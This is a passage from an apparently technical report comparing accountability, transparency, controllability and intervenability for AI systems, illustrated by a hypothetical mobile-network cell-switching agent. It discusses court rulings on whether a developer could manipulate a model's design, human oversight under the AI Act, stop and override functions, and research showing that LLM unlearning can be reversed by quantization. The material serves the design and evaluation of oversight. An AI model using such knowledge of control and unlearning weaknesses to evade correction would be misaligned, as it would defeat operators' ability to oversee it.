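Two courts dealt with the two designations because they were made under different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation before it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. The government version had a monitoring tool, but it couldn't intervene and Anthropic couldn't read its results. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its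 lack of trust in the company.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority therefore treated the developer's ability to influence its model as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and pointed to the California ruling.

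On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), partly because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

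The California court's findings concern access to a model that is already running, whereas the fear Katsas described concerns the model's design. Both can be accurate, because a developer with no control point in the running model still decides how to train the next version. TS 8200 treats control points as part of the system's interface, so a developer whose only influence is through training would not be a controller, even though the department would still depend on the developer's decisions.

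But every supplier of AI models has this influence, so it alone can't justify singling out one company. The government also needed a reason to expect that Anthropic would misuse its influence. The California court found no such reason in the evidence, while the appeals court, applying a different law, considered the department's fear reasonable.

Chinese policy has addressed who controls technology since at least 2015, when the National Security Law called for core information technology and critical infrastructure to be "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*). A national standard from 2018, GB/T 36630.1, explains the term by listing the customer's rights to make decisions about its data, to control the product and to choose a different one. Foreign companies objected that such requirements could force them to reveal source code and could favour Chinese suppliers.

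The Chinese standard and the ISO/IEC definition can give opposite results. If only the software firm could stop the cell-switching agent, the agent would be controllable under ISO/IEC 22989, because the firm is an external agent. It would do badly under the Chinese standard, because the customer would lack control of its own product. The Pentagon's concern about Anthropic is closer to the Chinese meaning than to the ISO/IEC one.

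The mobile company could avoid the ambiguity by specifying in its contract that the night-shift engineer can wake any cell and that the software firm can update the agent only after the company approves the change. This restriction would stop the firm from quietly altering the agent's priorities, but it would also delay an urgent repair at night if nobody at the company were available to approve it.

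## Intervenability: two meanings from privacy and from AI quality

Privacy engineers use "intervenability" to mean a resident's ability to do something if they don't want the agent to use records of where their phone has been. In AI quality standards, the same word means the mobile company's ability to step in before the agent causes harm. A contract can let the night-shift engineer wake any cell without helping that resident at all. The privacy meaning is older, and the ISO/IEC definition for AI has no source note connecting the two.

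### The privacy protection goals

A company can meet the classic security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability and still treat its customers badly. For example, a mobile company could store every phone's location for ten years, keep hackers out and never lose or alter a record. Its customers might still not know about the records and would have no way to get them removed.

In 2009, Martin Rost and Andreas Pfitzmann re-examined the classic goals from the viewpoint of data protection in the German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. Two years later, in the same journal, Rost and Kirsten Bock connected the new protection goals with privacy by design, the principle of building privacy into a system from the start. *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, which applies the goals to electronic identity cards, names three that complement the classic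 ones:

- **Unlinkability** means that nobody can link privacy-relevant data across areas with different purposes and contexts. For example, the marketing department cannot combine the agent's location records with customers' bills.
- **Transparency** means that people can understand and reconstruct how an organisation processes the data.
- **Intervenability** means that the parties involved can interfere with current or planned processing, in order to correct or counterbalance it.

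Intervenability depends on transparency, because a resident who has never heard of the location records can't object to them. Unlinkability can make intervention harder. If the company removes every name and number from the records, a resident has less to worry about, but the company may be unable to find that resident's records when asked to delete them.

*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) arranges the six goals on three axes, with confidentiality opposite availability, unlinkability opposite transparency, and integrity opposite intervenability. Integrity keeps data and processes as they are, while intervenability requires that somebody be able to change them. A hash-chained log has this conflict because it exposes every deletion, including one that a person has a legal right to. The company could reduce the problem by keeping personal details in a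 separate file and only their hashes in the chain.

### The Standard Data Protection Model

German data protection authorities turned these goals into a working method, the Standard Data Protection Model. The model translates the legal requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into technical and organisational measures, according to *The standard data protection model* by Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). A sub-group of the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities, develops the model. The latest revision is version 3.1a, according to 2B Advice's *What is the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM)?* (2025).

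The model uses the six goals and adds data minimisation, which means processing no more personal data than necessary. Hansen (2024), in *How to implement data protection*, notes that even the classic security goals are viewed from the perspective of the person whose data an organisation processes. For example, availability includes whether residents can access their own records.

The model groups under intervenability the rights that let a person act on the processing, including access to the data, correction, erasure, restriction, objection and human intervention in an automated decision. Access changes nothing by itself, but a resident needs it to find out that the company has placed their phone in the wrong village. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can also intervene by ordering a company to correct or erase data, or by banning the processing altogether.

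A company has to prepare for such requests when it designs the system. The model's suggested measures include database fields for consents and objections, a single contact point for requests, and the ability to switch off one function without disabling the rest. If the mobile company can remove a phone from the agent's data only by shutting down the agent, it would lose all the electricity savings by accepting a single objection, and so would have a strong incentive to refuse.

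### Preventing harm in the AI quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 defines intervenability as the degree to which an operator can intervene in an AI system's functioning in time "to prevent harm or hazard". The wording is the same in the 2022 draft of the first edition and the ISO/IEC draft of the second, but the entry has moved. The 2022 draft listed it among the terms for quality in use, although it explained the term in the clause on product quality. The later draft lists it under product quality.

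"Harm" and "hazard" imply different deadlines for intervention. In ISO/IEC's safety vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm. When the agent switches off the valley's only cell at 02:14, the hazard begins at once, but harm occurs only if someone needs help and can't call, as happens to the resident at 02:40. Restoring coverage at 02:29 would therefore prevent that harm, but to prevent the hazard the company would have to act before 02:14. A buyer who puts the definition into a contract should specify which deadline applies.

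ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022) explains that the key to intervenability is enabling someone to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. TS 8200 sets similar conditions for controllability but doesn't require the new state to be safe. The extent of intervenability also depends on the scenario. The company might restore coverage in time on an ordinary night but not during a storm that has cut power to half the cells.

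For this agent, a stop command leads to a safe state only if it also wakes enough cells to cover every village.

ISO/IEC also compare intervenability with *operability*, the degree to which a system has attributes that make it easy to operate and control. Operability emphasises the interface, but ISO/IEC call intervenability "more fundamental from a quality perspective" because its purpose is to prevent harm.

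This is convincing as a ranking of purposes, since a good interface is useless without a working function behind it. But a system's intervenability often depends partly on its operability. If the cell takes six minutes to wake and an engineer needs another twenty-five to find the command in a badly designed menu, the delay from the menu alone makes the intervention too late for the call at 02:40.

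### Who intervenes, in what, for whom and how fast

Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, breaks intervention down into who, where, when and how. Similar questions separate the privacy meaning from the AI quality meaning:

| | Privacy engineering | AI quality |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervenes? | People whose data an organisation processes, and supervisory authorities | The operator |
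| In what? | Current or planned data processing | The functioning of an AI system |
| For whose benefit? | The people the data concern | Anyone the system could harm |
| How fast? | Usually within a month under the GDPR | Before the harm or hazard occurs |

In the AI quality column, the mobile company holds the power to intervene, while in the privacy engineering column the residents and the authority use that power against the company. A company could therefore score higher on intervenability in the AI quality sense by taking more control over the agent, without giving the residents any control.

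The time limits differ just as much. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to most requests, and two more if they are complex or numerous. Someone who objects to the use of their location data could wait a month for an answer, which may be tolerable in a dispute about records but not when someone needs an ambulance.

The privacy meaning also covers the company, because "the parties involved" in processing include the organisation responsible for it. If a contractor that processes location data for the mobile company starts selling it, the company needs to be able to stop the contractor. This is close to the AI quality meaning, but the purpose is still to protect people from misuse of their data.

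### What the word means in the 6G list

Fettweis and colleagues added intervenability to their list for communication systems but did not say which meaning they intended. They open their paper with household robots and warn that systems that can harm people need safe designs, so a reader could take the word to mean that an operator can stop a robot before it hurts someone.

The four co-authors more likely meant intervenability in the privacy sense. They chose their characteristics with a focus on security and privacy, and they describe unlinkability as an aspect of privacy. Their list also includes transparency, so it covers all three of the newer privacy goals. Controllability has its own entry, which arguably already covered an operator's ability to intervene. The references include an article by Gritta Wolf and Pfitzmann on how protection goals affect one another, but not ISO/IEC 25059.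 One of the co-authors, Stefan Köpsell, belongs to the privacy and security chair at TU Dresden, where Pfitzmann was a professor.

This evidence is not conclusive. The article by Wolf and Pfitzmann dates from 2000, before the new goals existed, and the team may have wanted a word broad enough for both meanings. But a 6G designer who has to build something from the list needs to settle which meaning applies, because the privacy meaning requires a way to handle customers' objections, while the AI quality meaning requires an emergency command.

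### An objection to location data

Suppose the agent counts the phones near each cell and keeps a cell on if it finds at least three. Exactly three phones are in the valley at night, and one owner objects to the use of their location.

The objection is a clear case of intervenability in the privacy sense. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis, the GDPR requires it to stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the owner's interests. If the company relies on consent, the owner can withdraw that consent. Intervenability in the AI quality sense does not help the phone's owner, who is not the operator. The engineer can wake and stop cells, but this does not remove any location records.

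But honouring the objection could be dangerous, because the agent would now count two phones and switch off the cell, leaving the objector and both neighbours without coverage. The company would then need intervenability in the AI quality sense, since an engineer would have to notice that the cell was off and switch it back on.

The company could avoid the conflict by keeping at least one cell on for every village, regardless of the count. It could also count phones without storing which ones they are. Such a count reveals little about anyone in a city, but in a hamlet with one house, a drop from one to zero at night may reveal that the house is empty. Removing the phone's number therefore does not necessarily make the data anonymous.

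### A dropped emergency call

Suppose a resident is already talking to the ambulance service at 02:14 when the agent switches off the cell, and the call drops. An engineer sees the alarm and restores coverage within a minute. The stop and wake commands both work, but the resident has still lost the connection during an emergency call.

In the AI quality sense, the company had no intervenability in this scenario. The harm occurred at the same moment as the agent's action, so nobody could have reacted in time to prevent it. The company would still get an excellent result on a test that measured only how quickly the engineer can wake a cell, because such a test would not detect this problem.

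The company could have the agent announce every switch-off ten minutes ahead, giving the engineer time to veto it. For calls already in progress, an automatic rule that keeps the cell on until those calls end is more reliable. It protects the caller without human intervention, which suggests that high intervenability is sometimes the wrong goal.

Privacy rights can't restore the call either. The resident could ask for the call records and have errors in them corrected, and these records might support a claim for compensation. Making the company pay is accountability in the sense of answering for harm.

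### Erasing a person from a trained model

Erasing personal data is harder when a model has been trained on it. Suppose the software firm trained its forecasting model on two years of phone locations, and a former resident asks the firm to erase theirs. Deleting the records from a database may take only an afternoon, but they have already influenced the model's parameters, and no single parameter reflects only that person's data.

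The most thorough solution is to retrain the model without the records, which can take as much computation as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a method that takes less. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines their outputs. If there are twenty equal parts and one person's records are all in the same part, the developer can erase them by retraining only one of the twenty models. However, the developer has to divide the data before the first training, and the forecasts may be less accurate because each model learns from less data.

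For large language models, many researchers instead adjust the finished model until it stops reproducing the unwanted material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods of this kind that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter, a routine way to save memory. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the parameters, and compression undid the small changes that had suppressed it.

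In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues restored supposedly forgotten content by training models on a small amount of loosely related text. A company that updates its model after an erasure could accidentally restore erased content in the same way. The experiments show that a test immediately after the erasure is not enough, though they cover only particular methods for language models and don't show that every method fails.

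A traffic model may also contain far less about any one person than a language model that has memorised a name and address. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case whether it is. If nobody can extract anything about the former resident from the traffic model, it may contain no personal data to erase.

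A person who asks a company to erase their data from a trained model cannot easily check whether it did. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can prove erasure from the model's parameters alone, because training with and without a given data point can produce the same parameters. The evidence has to come from the procedure, such as an auditable record of the retraining. Without such a record, even a company that erases the data properly would not meet the verifiability condition for trustworthiness.

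The mobile company could score very well on intervenability in the AI quality sense, since it can take the forecasting model out of service in seconds. Doing so would leave the stored model unchanged, so the former resident's data would have the same influence when the company switched the model back on.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Much of its content resembles the AI quality meaning of intervenability, although it does not use the word. In VDE's summary, overseers must be able to understand, monitor and stop the system, and to interpret its output and disregard, override or reverse it.

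Understanding, monitoring and interpreting correspond to observing the state. The stop function corresponds to moving to a safe state, since the Act requires the system to halt in a safe state. Disregarding, overriding and reversing concern individual outputs. An engineer who rejects a proposed switch-off disregards it, one who orders the cell to stay on overrides it, and one who wakes a sleeping cell reverses it. But reversing an output does not necessarily undo its effects, as the dropped call shows.

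Human oversight is also broader than intervenability, because it depends on the people as well as the system. Article 14 covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to VDE, they must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. A deployer with a highly intervenable system could still fail to provide proper oversight, for example by leaving an untrained night guard in charge of it.

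The article gives affected people no control, although one of its aims is to protect their fundamental rights. The GDPR generally lets people demand human intervention and contest a decision if an AI system alone made it and it significantly affects them, as when the system refuses someone a phone contract after a credit check. An overseer, in this case an employee, then reviews the refusal and may override it. The customer exercises intervenability in the privacy sense, but the employee can help only if the system accepts the override.

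### The draft standard for human oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 sets out terminology, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. According to CEN's scope statement, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its public enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Like the drafts on logging and transparency, it gives providers no presumption of conformity yet. CEN-CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote if the enquiry across CEN's members is positive.

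The table of contents in the CEN draft shows more attention to time than the general wording of Article 14. It has a clause on the reaction timeframe and another on cases where human intervention in real time is technically infeasible, which would include the dropped call. It also divides oversight measures into three categories, which would suit different decisions by the cell-switching agent:

| Category in the draft | Possible use for the agent |
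|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Checking in the morning whether the agent left too many city cells on |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Warning the engineer when a village has only one working cell left |
| Continuous monitoring | Watching the whole network during a storm |

An engineer who watches a quiet screen for five hours may miss the one event that matters, so continuous monitoring is not necessarily the safest option. Alerts avoid this problem if they are rare and correct. The draft's clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias address the risk that the person on duty will react poorly.

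The functional requirements for the intervention itself fall under four headings: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Safe state transition closely matches ISO/IEC's account of intervenability, so a company could test its intervenability and part of its oversight with the same exercise, provided it also checks whether the engineer understood what was happening.

Providers may leave some measures to the deployer, and the draft limits the residual risk in such cases. This matters when a software firm sells an agent without an alert for villages with only one cell left and tells the mobile company to build one. The company would need enough information from the firm to build the alert, and coverage would be at risk until it worked.

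An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The draft listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Its title indicates that it offers guidance, so a provider that needs requirements for Article 14 will have to consult the European text.

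## How the four characteristics overlap and conflict

The mobile company could record how quickly an engineer can wake a cell as a measure of controllability, intervenability or both. If one test can measure two characteristics, they may not be separate properties. Asking whether a system could have one without the other is a simple way to check each pair.

### Comparing the pairs

The table applies this test in both directions. Accountability here means being able to trace an action to whoever did it. Intervenability, in the AI quality sense used here, means the operator can step in before harm occurs.

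| Pair | The one on the left without the other | The one on the right without the other |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, transparency | Yes: signed logs identify the sender of every command, but the company shows them to nobody outside | Yes: the company publishes the agent's error rate, but its engineers share a password |
| Accountability, controllability | Yes: the log shows that the agent switched off the cell, but nobody can change what the agent does | Yes: engineers can wake any cell, but nothing records who did |
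| Accountability, intervenability | Yes: the log names the engineer whose command arrived too late | Yes: somebody restored coverage in time, but nobody can find out who |
| Transparency, controllability | Yes: the software firm explains every limitation but sells the agent without any controls | Yes: the engineer can halt the agent but doesn't know where its forecasts fail |
| Transparency, intervenability | Yes: everyone knows that the agent may switch off a village's last cell, but waking it takes an hour | Yes: an alarm and a fast wake command prevent harm, but the firm keeps the agent's design and data secret |
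| Controllability, intervenability | Yes: the firm changes a setting three days after receiving an email | No: an operator who can intervene in time can intervene |

In eleven of the twelve ordered pairs of characteristics, a system can have the first without the second, so the four terms mostly name separate properties. The exception is that any system with intervenability is also controllable.

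Accountability in the sense of answering for an action is harder to separate from transparency. ISO/IEC TS 5723 includes disclosing results in this obligation, and Bovens says the actor must explain its conduct to a forum. A company that told the regulator nothing would not be answering to it. But the company could answer to the regulator without informing the residents, so this sense of accountability includes transparency only towards the forum.

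Intervenability can exist without controllability in the privacy sense, but not in the AI quality sense. The company might delete a resident's location records on request even though nobody can change what the agent does. The reverse is also possible, if engineers can wake any cell but the company ignores every request from residents.

### Overlap of meaning and practical dependence

Two properties overlap in meaning when the definition of one contains part of the other. One property depends on another in practice when their definitions are separate but people need the second to make good use of the first.

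Suppose the engineer's console goes blank and the engineer presses a button that wakes every cell. The engineer has changed what the system does without knowing the state of any cell, so controllability as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it does not include information about the system's state. In practice, the engineer still needs that information, because without it they had to guess that something was wrong and may have woken 300 cells to restore one.

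TS 8200 requires a controllable system to represent its state to the controller, which makes this dependence an overlap. The overlap with transparency is small, because the engineer needs to know what one cell is doing now, while transparency mostly concerns the system's features, limitations and design, and extends to more people than the engineer.

Transparency and the tracing sense of accountability overlap more in some documents than in others. The 2022 draft of the AI quality model that CEN later adopted describes transparent systems as ones that "document, log or display their internal processes", so a better log would improve both characteristics. In privacy engineering, Hansen and colleagues list accountability as another word for transparency. Transparency in their sense requires being able to reconstruct how an organisation processed data, which is impossible without a record of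 what happened. But the record need not show who did it, so the two properties still differ.

A company that finds an overlap between characteristics should check that it is not counting one improvement twice. If one characteristic depends on another, the company should look for the weakest part. For example, if alarms report 90 of 100 dangerous outages and engineers fix 80% of those in time, they fix 72. If the alarms reported all 100, the engineers would fix 80 without any change to the controls.

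### Is intervenability redundant?

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as the ability of a human or another external agent to intervene. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in a timely manner. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard. A critic could therefore argue that intervenability introduces no new ability and differs only in who intervenes and why.

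The drafts of the AI quality model support this argument. The 2022 draft relates both user controllability and intervenability to controllability in ISO/IEC 22989. It explains user controllability under the heading "Controllability", as a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene, so the explanation isn't specific to users. In the 2025 draft from CEN, the explanation refers to timely intervention and to a controller, who could be the operator. It adds that taking control is important where someone has to "handle negative consequences". Intervenability adds very little to user controllability when it is explained this way.

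One reply is that preventing harm sets a different threshold. Suppose the agent leaves forty city cells on because it expects a concert crowd that never comes. An engineer who corrects this within an hour intervenes in time to save most of the electricity, but an hour would be far too long in the valley. The critic can answer that these are two deadlines for the same ability, and that a buyer could put both in the contract without needing a second characteristic.

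The reply is more convincing about the intervention's result than about its speed. If a stop command takes effect within a second but leaves the valley's cell off, it is fast but prevents no harm. To assess intervenability, a tester has to know which states are safe, whereas the definition of user controllability doesn't mention safety.

The 2025 draft also has a "fail safe" item under safety, but it doesn't cover cases where an operator needs to intervene although nothing has failed. In the general software model, ISO/IEC 25010, a fail-safe product automatically puts itself into a safe condition after a failure, without an operator. For example, a cell could wake by itself whenever it loses contact with the agent. But an agent that switches off the valley's cell because it forecasts no traffic is working as specified, so a fail-safe function would do nothing, while an operator could still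 intervene.

Another reply is that the operator is not the user. The cell-switching agent doesn't show this clearly, because the engineer works for the mobile company. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is the user and the taxi company is the operator. A taxi with an emergency button but no remote connection has user controllability without intervenability. If it has a remote connection but no button, the reverse is true. However, this reply distinguishes intervenability only from user controllability, because the general definition of controllability includes both users and operators.

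The critic also has no good answer to the privacy meaning of intervenability. A resident who asks the company to delete old location records from an archive isn't intervening in the agent's functioning, since the agent may never use that archive. The resident usually has no control point either, and must ask an organisation to act.

Whether intervenability is redundant therefore depends on which definitions a person compares:

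| Intervenability | Compared with | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI quality meaning | Controllability in ISO/IEC 22989 | Partly: it implies controllability but adds a deadline and a purpose |
| AI quality meaning | User controllability, as the 2025 draft defines it | No: the user and the operator can be different people |
| AI quality meaning | User controllability, as the 2025 draft explains it | Almost: only the need to prevent harm remains |
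| Privacy meaning | Any of these | No |

Fettweis and colleagues list both controllability and intervenability for communication systems. They probably meant intervenability in the privacy sense, which controllability does not fully cover. If they meant it in the AI quality sense, much of it repeats controllability.

### How protection goals affect each other

Properties with separate meanings can still conflict. Wolf and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Properties of protection goals and their integration into a user interface*, studied this for the goals of secure communication. Köpsell and Pfitzmann (2024), in *Security and Cryptography II*, a lecture at TU Dresden, present the relations as a diagram of nine goals, in which one goal can imply, strengthen or weaken another:

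- Legal enforceability implies accountability, because a court needs proof.
- Accountability implies integrity, because the proof has to concern exactly the message that somebody sent.
- Confidentiality and anonymity strengthen each other. An outsider who can't read a message can't learn the sender's name from it, and an outsider who doesn't know who is talking to whom finds it harder to guess the content.
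- Anonymity weakens accountability, because it is harder to prove who did something if nobody knows who they are.

In this diagram, "accountability" means that senders and recipients cannot successfully deny having sent or received a message, which is close to the tracing sense. "Legal enforceability" means that a user can be held liable for legal responsibilities within a reasonable time, which is closer to answering for an action. The link between them helps explain when answering requires tracing. The mobile company's head of network operations could accept responsibility for the outage without a log, but a court would need evidence against a company that denied everything.

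Anonymity and accountability are the only pair in the diagram where one goal weakens the other. Köpsell and Pfitzmann point out that this doesn't make them incompatible. The diagram shows only the main relations and doesn't formally define "weakens". Fettweis and colleagues, who include Köpsell, give another example, in which confidentiality and availability weaken each other.

The diagram is a useful starting point for AI systems, but it doesn't include transparency, controllability or intervenability. Anyone who applies it to the cell-switching agent has to work out separately how these characteristics relate.

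### Easing the conflicts

Disclosure conflicts with confidentiality when the same information is useful to both the public and attackers. Residents have good reason to want a live map of sleeping cells, but a saboteur could use it to find a village where cutting one cable would block every mobile call. The company could give the live map to the regulator and the emergency services, and publish last month's map for everyone else. Residents could then check whether their village had lost coverage, but too late to make other arrangements for that night.

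Disclosing information in stages is also safer. A diagram of the same goals in *Mehrseitige IT-Sicherheit und technischer Datenschutz* (Federrath, 2006) shows that confidentiality can only decrease, while integrity and accountability can only increase. *Multilateral Security* (Pfitzmann, 2006) explains that confidentiality is different because nobody can make published information secret again, and compensation can't repair the loss. The company should therefore begin with the smallest audience that can act on the information and add readers later if needed.

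Federrath's rule about accountability works for a signed message that the recipient keeps, but not for the agent's log, because actions become untraceable when the company overwrites old entries. The company also can't reliably add a name later if nobody recorded it at the time.

Detailed logs conflict with privacy. A log that names engineers lets the regulator find out who overruled the agent at 02:14, but it also lets a manager count each engineer's mistakes and measure how long each one looked at the console. Pfitzmann recommends pseudonyms where accountability is required, so the log might identify someone only as "Engineer 7". In Federrath's example of a purchase, a trustee knows which customer uses which pseudonym. The mobile company could give that role to an outside lawyer, who would reveal the engineer's name only after a serious incident.

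Pseudonyms protect an engineer less well than they protect one customer among thousands. Köpsell and Pfitzmann explain that anonymity is stronger when a person belongs to a larger group whose members behave similarly. If only one engineer works each night, that group has one member at 02:14, and anyone with the staff roster can identify them. The company could restrict access to the roster, or it could record less. It needs to know who sent a command to a cell, but it may not need to know who only looked at the console.

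A stop function can also be an entry point for attackers. Someone who steals an engineer's password can send the same commands as the engineer, and every extra person or device with access adds another way in. Stricter security makes such attacks harder, but Fettweis and colleagues note that it often makes systems less usable. It can also reduce intervenability. If a second engineer had to approve every command and took twenty minutes to find, coverage in the valley would return at 02:49 instead of 02:29, nine minutes after the resident tried to call an ambulance.

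The company can ease this conflict by setting stricter conditions for the commands that would do the most damage in the wrong hands. One engineer's login may be enough for a wake command, since a false one only wastes electricity, but two people should approve a switch-off command, since a false one could leave a village without coverage. This works because the agent can safely leave the equipment on while it waits for approval. A driverless taxi on a motorway may have no such safe state, because both stopping and continuing can be dangerous. Its operator could give one person immediate access in an emergency, alert a second person at the same time and review every use of that access the next day. An attacker could still get in, but would be more likely to be noticed.

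Pfitzmann calls the wider approach "multilateral security". Each party states its goals, the parties recognise their conflicts and negotiate a compromise, and each can then enforce its goals within that compromise. For the log, the company would have to negotiate with its engineers before choosing what to record. The residents are in a weaker position, because they have no contract with the software firm and may not know that the agent exists.

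### Combining characteristics into a score

Conflicts and overlaps both affect a combined score. Suppose adding engineers' names to the log raises accountability from 5 to 8 and lowers privacy from 8 to 5. A total that includes both stays the same even though the system has changed. If the catalogue lists accountability but not privacy, the company would gain three points. If two characteristics overlap, a single change to the log could improve both items. Fettweis and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to analyse how the characteristics are correlated before relying on a weighted result.

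They discuss three choices for anyone who designs a measure of trustworthiness:

- **One number or a vector.** A vector is a list with one value for each characteristic. Consumer magazines often publish both, so readers can adjust the overall grade to their own needs.
- **Absolute or relative to expectations.** A relative value depends on what people currently expect of the system.
- **Fixed or changing with time.** A value that changes can reflect new threats, but it is useless to a buyer if it was valid only at the moment of measurement.

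The proposal of a fixed absolute value and a changing relative one suits an encryption method, because the method stays the same, but it suits an AI agent less well. If the software firm updates the agent every month, the time it takes to wake a cell could rise from six minutes to nine even though nobody's expectations have changed. An absolute score for the agent therefore needs a date and a version number.

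The agent's relative score could fall overnight even if nobody updated the agent. Pfitzmann notes that the level of security that people expect can change dramatically after a bad experience or a media report. After the outage in the valley, other villages might demand coverage they had never thought about, and the same agent would score lower against the new expectations.

ITU-T's *A trust index model for information and communication technology infrastructures and services* (Recommendation Y.3057, 2021) defines a trust index as a "composite and relative value" that combines several indicators into one benchmark.

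According to ITU's *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), the person or system deciding whether to trust something calculates its own "trust value" from both the index and the indicators. Two mobile companies could therefore start from the same index and reach different decisions. A careful buyer could also notice a weak characteristic behind a good index, provided that the seller supplies the indicators too.

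Another approach is to publish a short vector. Wang and colleagues describe RFC 8485, an Internet Engineering Task Force document that defines a "Vector of Trust" for digital identity. The vector has four components, including how well somebody checked a person's identity and how that person logs in. It is more informative than a single number and easier to read than a full set of data. Four values for accountability, transparency, controllability and intervenability would be just as easy to read, but they would need measures that people agree on.

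ITU-T has also worked on "Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond" (IMT-2020 is its name for 5G). This is the closest of these projects to the cell-switching agent, because an autonomous network makes many of its own operating decisions. Fettweis and colleagues cite it as one of several proposals for measuring trustworthiness as a whole.

### Two agents that swap ranks

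Suppose the mobile company compares two cell-switching agents and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every characteristic. Controllability is a yes-or-no property in ISO/IEC 22989, so the company scores how many of ten important functions an engineer can change. For intervenability, it counts in how many of ten trial emergencies the operator restores coverage in time. The numbers are invented:

| Characteristic | Agent A | Agent B |
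|---|---|---|
| Accountability (tracing) | 9 | 5 |
| Transparency | 8 | 6 |
| Controllability | 6 | 9 |
| Intervenability (AI quality) | 4 | 9 |

Agent A has better logs and documentation, while Agent B is easier to correct. The winner depends on how the company combines the scores:

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without intervenability | 7.67 | 6.67 | A |
| Average of all four | 6.75 | 7.25 | B |
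| Controllability and intervenability share one place | 7.33 | 6.67 | A |
| Average of all four, with a minimum of 5 for each | Fails | 7.25 | B |
| Average of all four, with a minimum of 6 for each | Fails | Fails | Neither |

When the average leaves out intervenability, the ability to intervene counts for a third of the result. Adding intervenability as a separate item raises this to half, and the agents swap ranks even though neither has changed. A seller of Agent B would prefer a catalogue that lists both controllability and intervenability.

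If the company considers the two items largely redundant, it can average them first and count the result once. For Agent A, this gives (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 and an overall score of (9 + 8 + 5) ÷ 3 = 7.33, which puts Agent A ahead again.

All three averages also let good logs make up for a failure to intervene, which is a more serious problem. Agent A's operator restored coverage too late in six of ten emergencies, and logs cannot connect those calls afterwards. Setting a minimum score for each characteristic prevents this. With a minimum of 5, Agent A fails on intervenability and Agent B wins. With a minimum of 6, Agent B also fails, on accountability, and the company should buy neither until one of them improves.

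The company has to apply the minimum before it merges any scores. Agent A's merged score for controllability and intervenability is 5, so the agent would pass a minimum of 5 despite the six late interventions. The company can therefore accept part of the redundancy argument by giving the two items one shared weight, but it should still test them separately.

Fettweis and colleagues argue that where systems can harm people, some characteristics must not be left to individual weighting, and that this is partly for regulators to address. For example, a regulator could set a minimum for intervenability and let each mobile company weight the rest. Without that minimum, a company that cared mainly about its electricity bill could give intervenability a weight close to zero, and the people in the valley would bear the risk.

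A minimum also makes small measurement errors more important. If Agent A's operator succeeds in 40% of emergencies in the long run, the operator still has a 37% chance of passing a ten-trial test by succeeding five or more times. With a hundred trials, the chance of reaching fifty successes falls to about 3%.

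## Measuring controllability in systems in use

The scores for agents A and B were invented. To get a real score, the mobile company would have to send commands to an agent and record whether it obeys an authorised controller and whether control passes to that controller in time. No published standard yet specifies which values to record or how good they must be.

### What the standards offer

TS 8200, the specification on controllability, has a clause on verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in practice. If the contract allows ten minutes for a wake command and the agent takes eight, the agent passes verification, but it fails validation if callers need coverage within five.

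ISO/IEC divide verification tests into functional and non-functional ones and give examples of how to document the results. They consider control effective if it achieves its purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span of control and works as intended. The stakeholders have to agree on what "acceptable" means before anyone can test this.

TS 25058, or ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), is more specific. For many characteristics, such as learnability, it refers testers to the measures in ISO/IEC 25023, the standard with the audit-trail ratio. For user controllability it refers them to TS 8200 instead, and lists four things to check for each control function:

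- whether the system carries out a correct instruction and stays in its current state after an incorrect one
- how long the whole process takes, and how long each part takes
- whether the function still works when something breaks, which testers can find out by causing faults on purpose
- how many operations the controller has to perform

An engineer could check the first item by sending a wake command with a mistyped cell number and seeing whether the agent leaves every other cell alone, and the third by cutting the link to a cell while it is waking. ISO/IEC also call for tests of useful combinations of functions and of each step in a control transfer.

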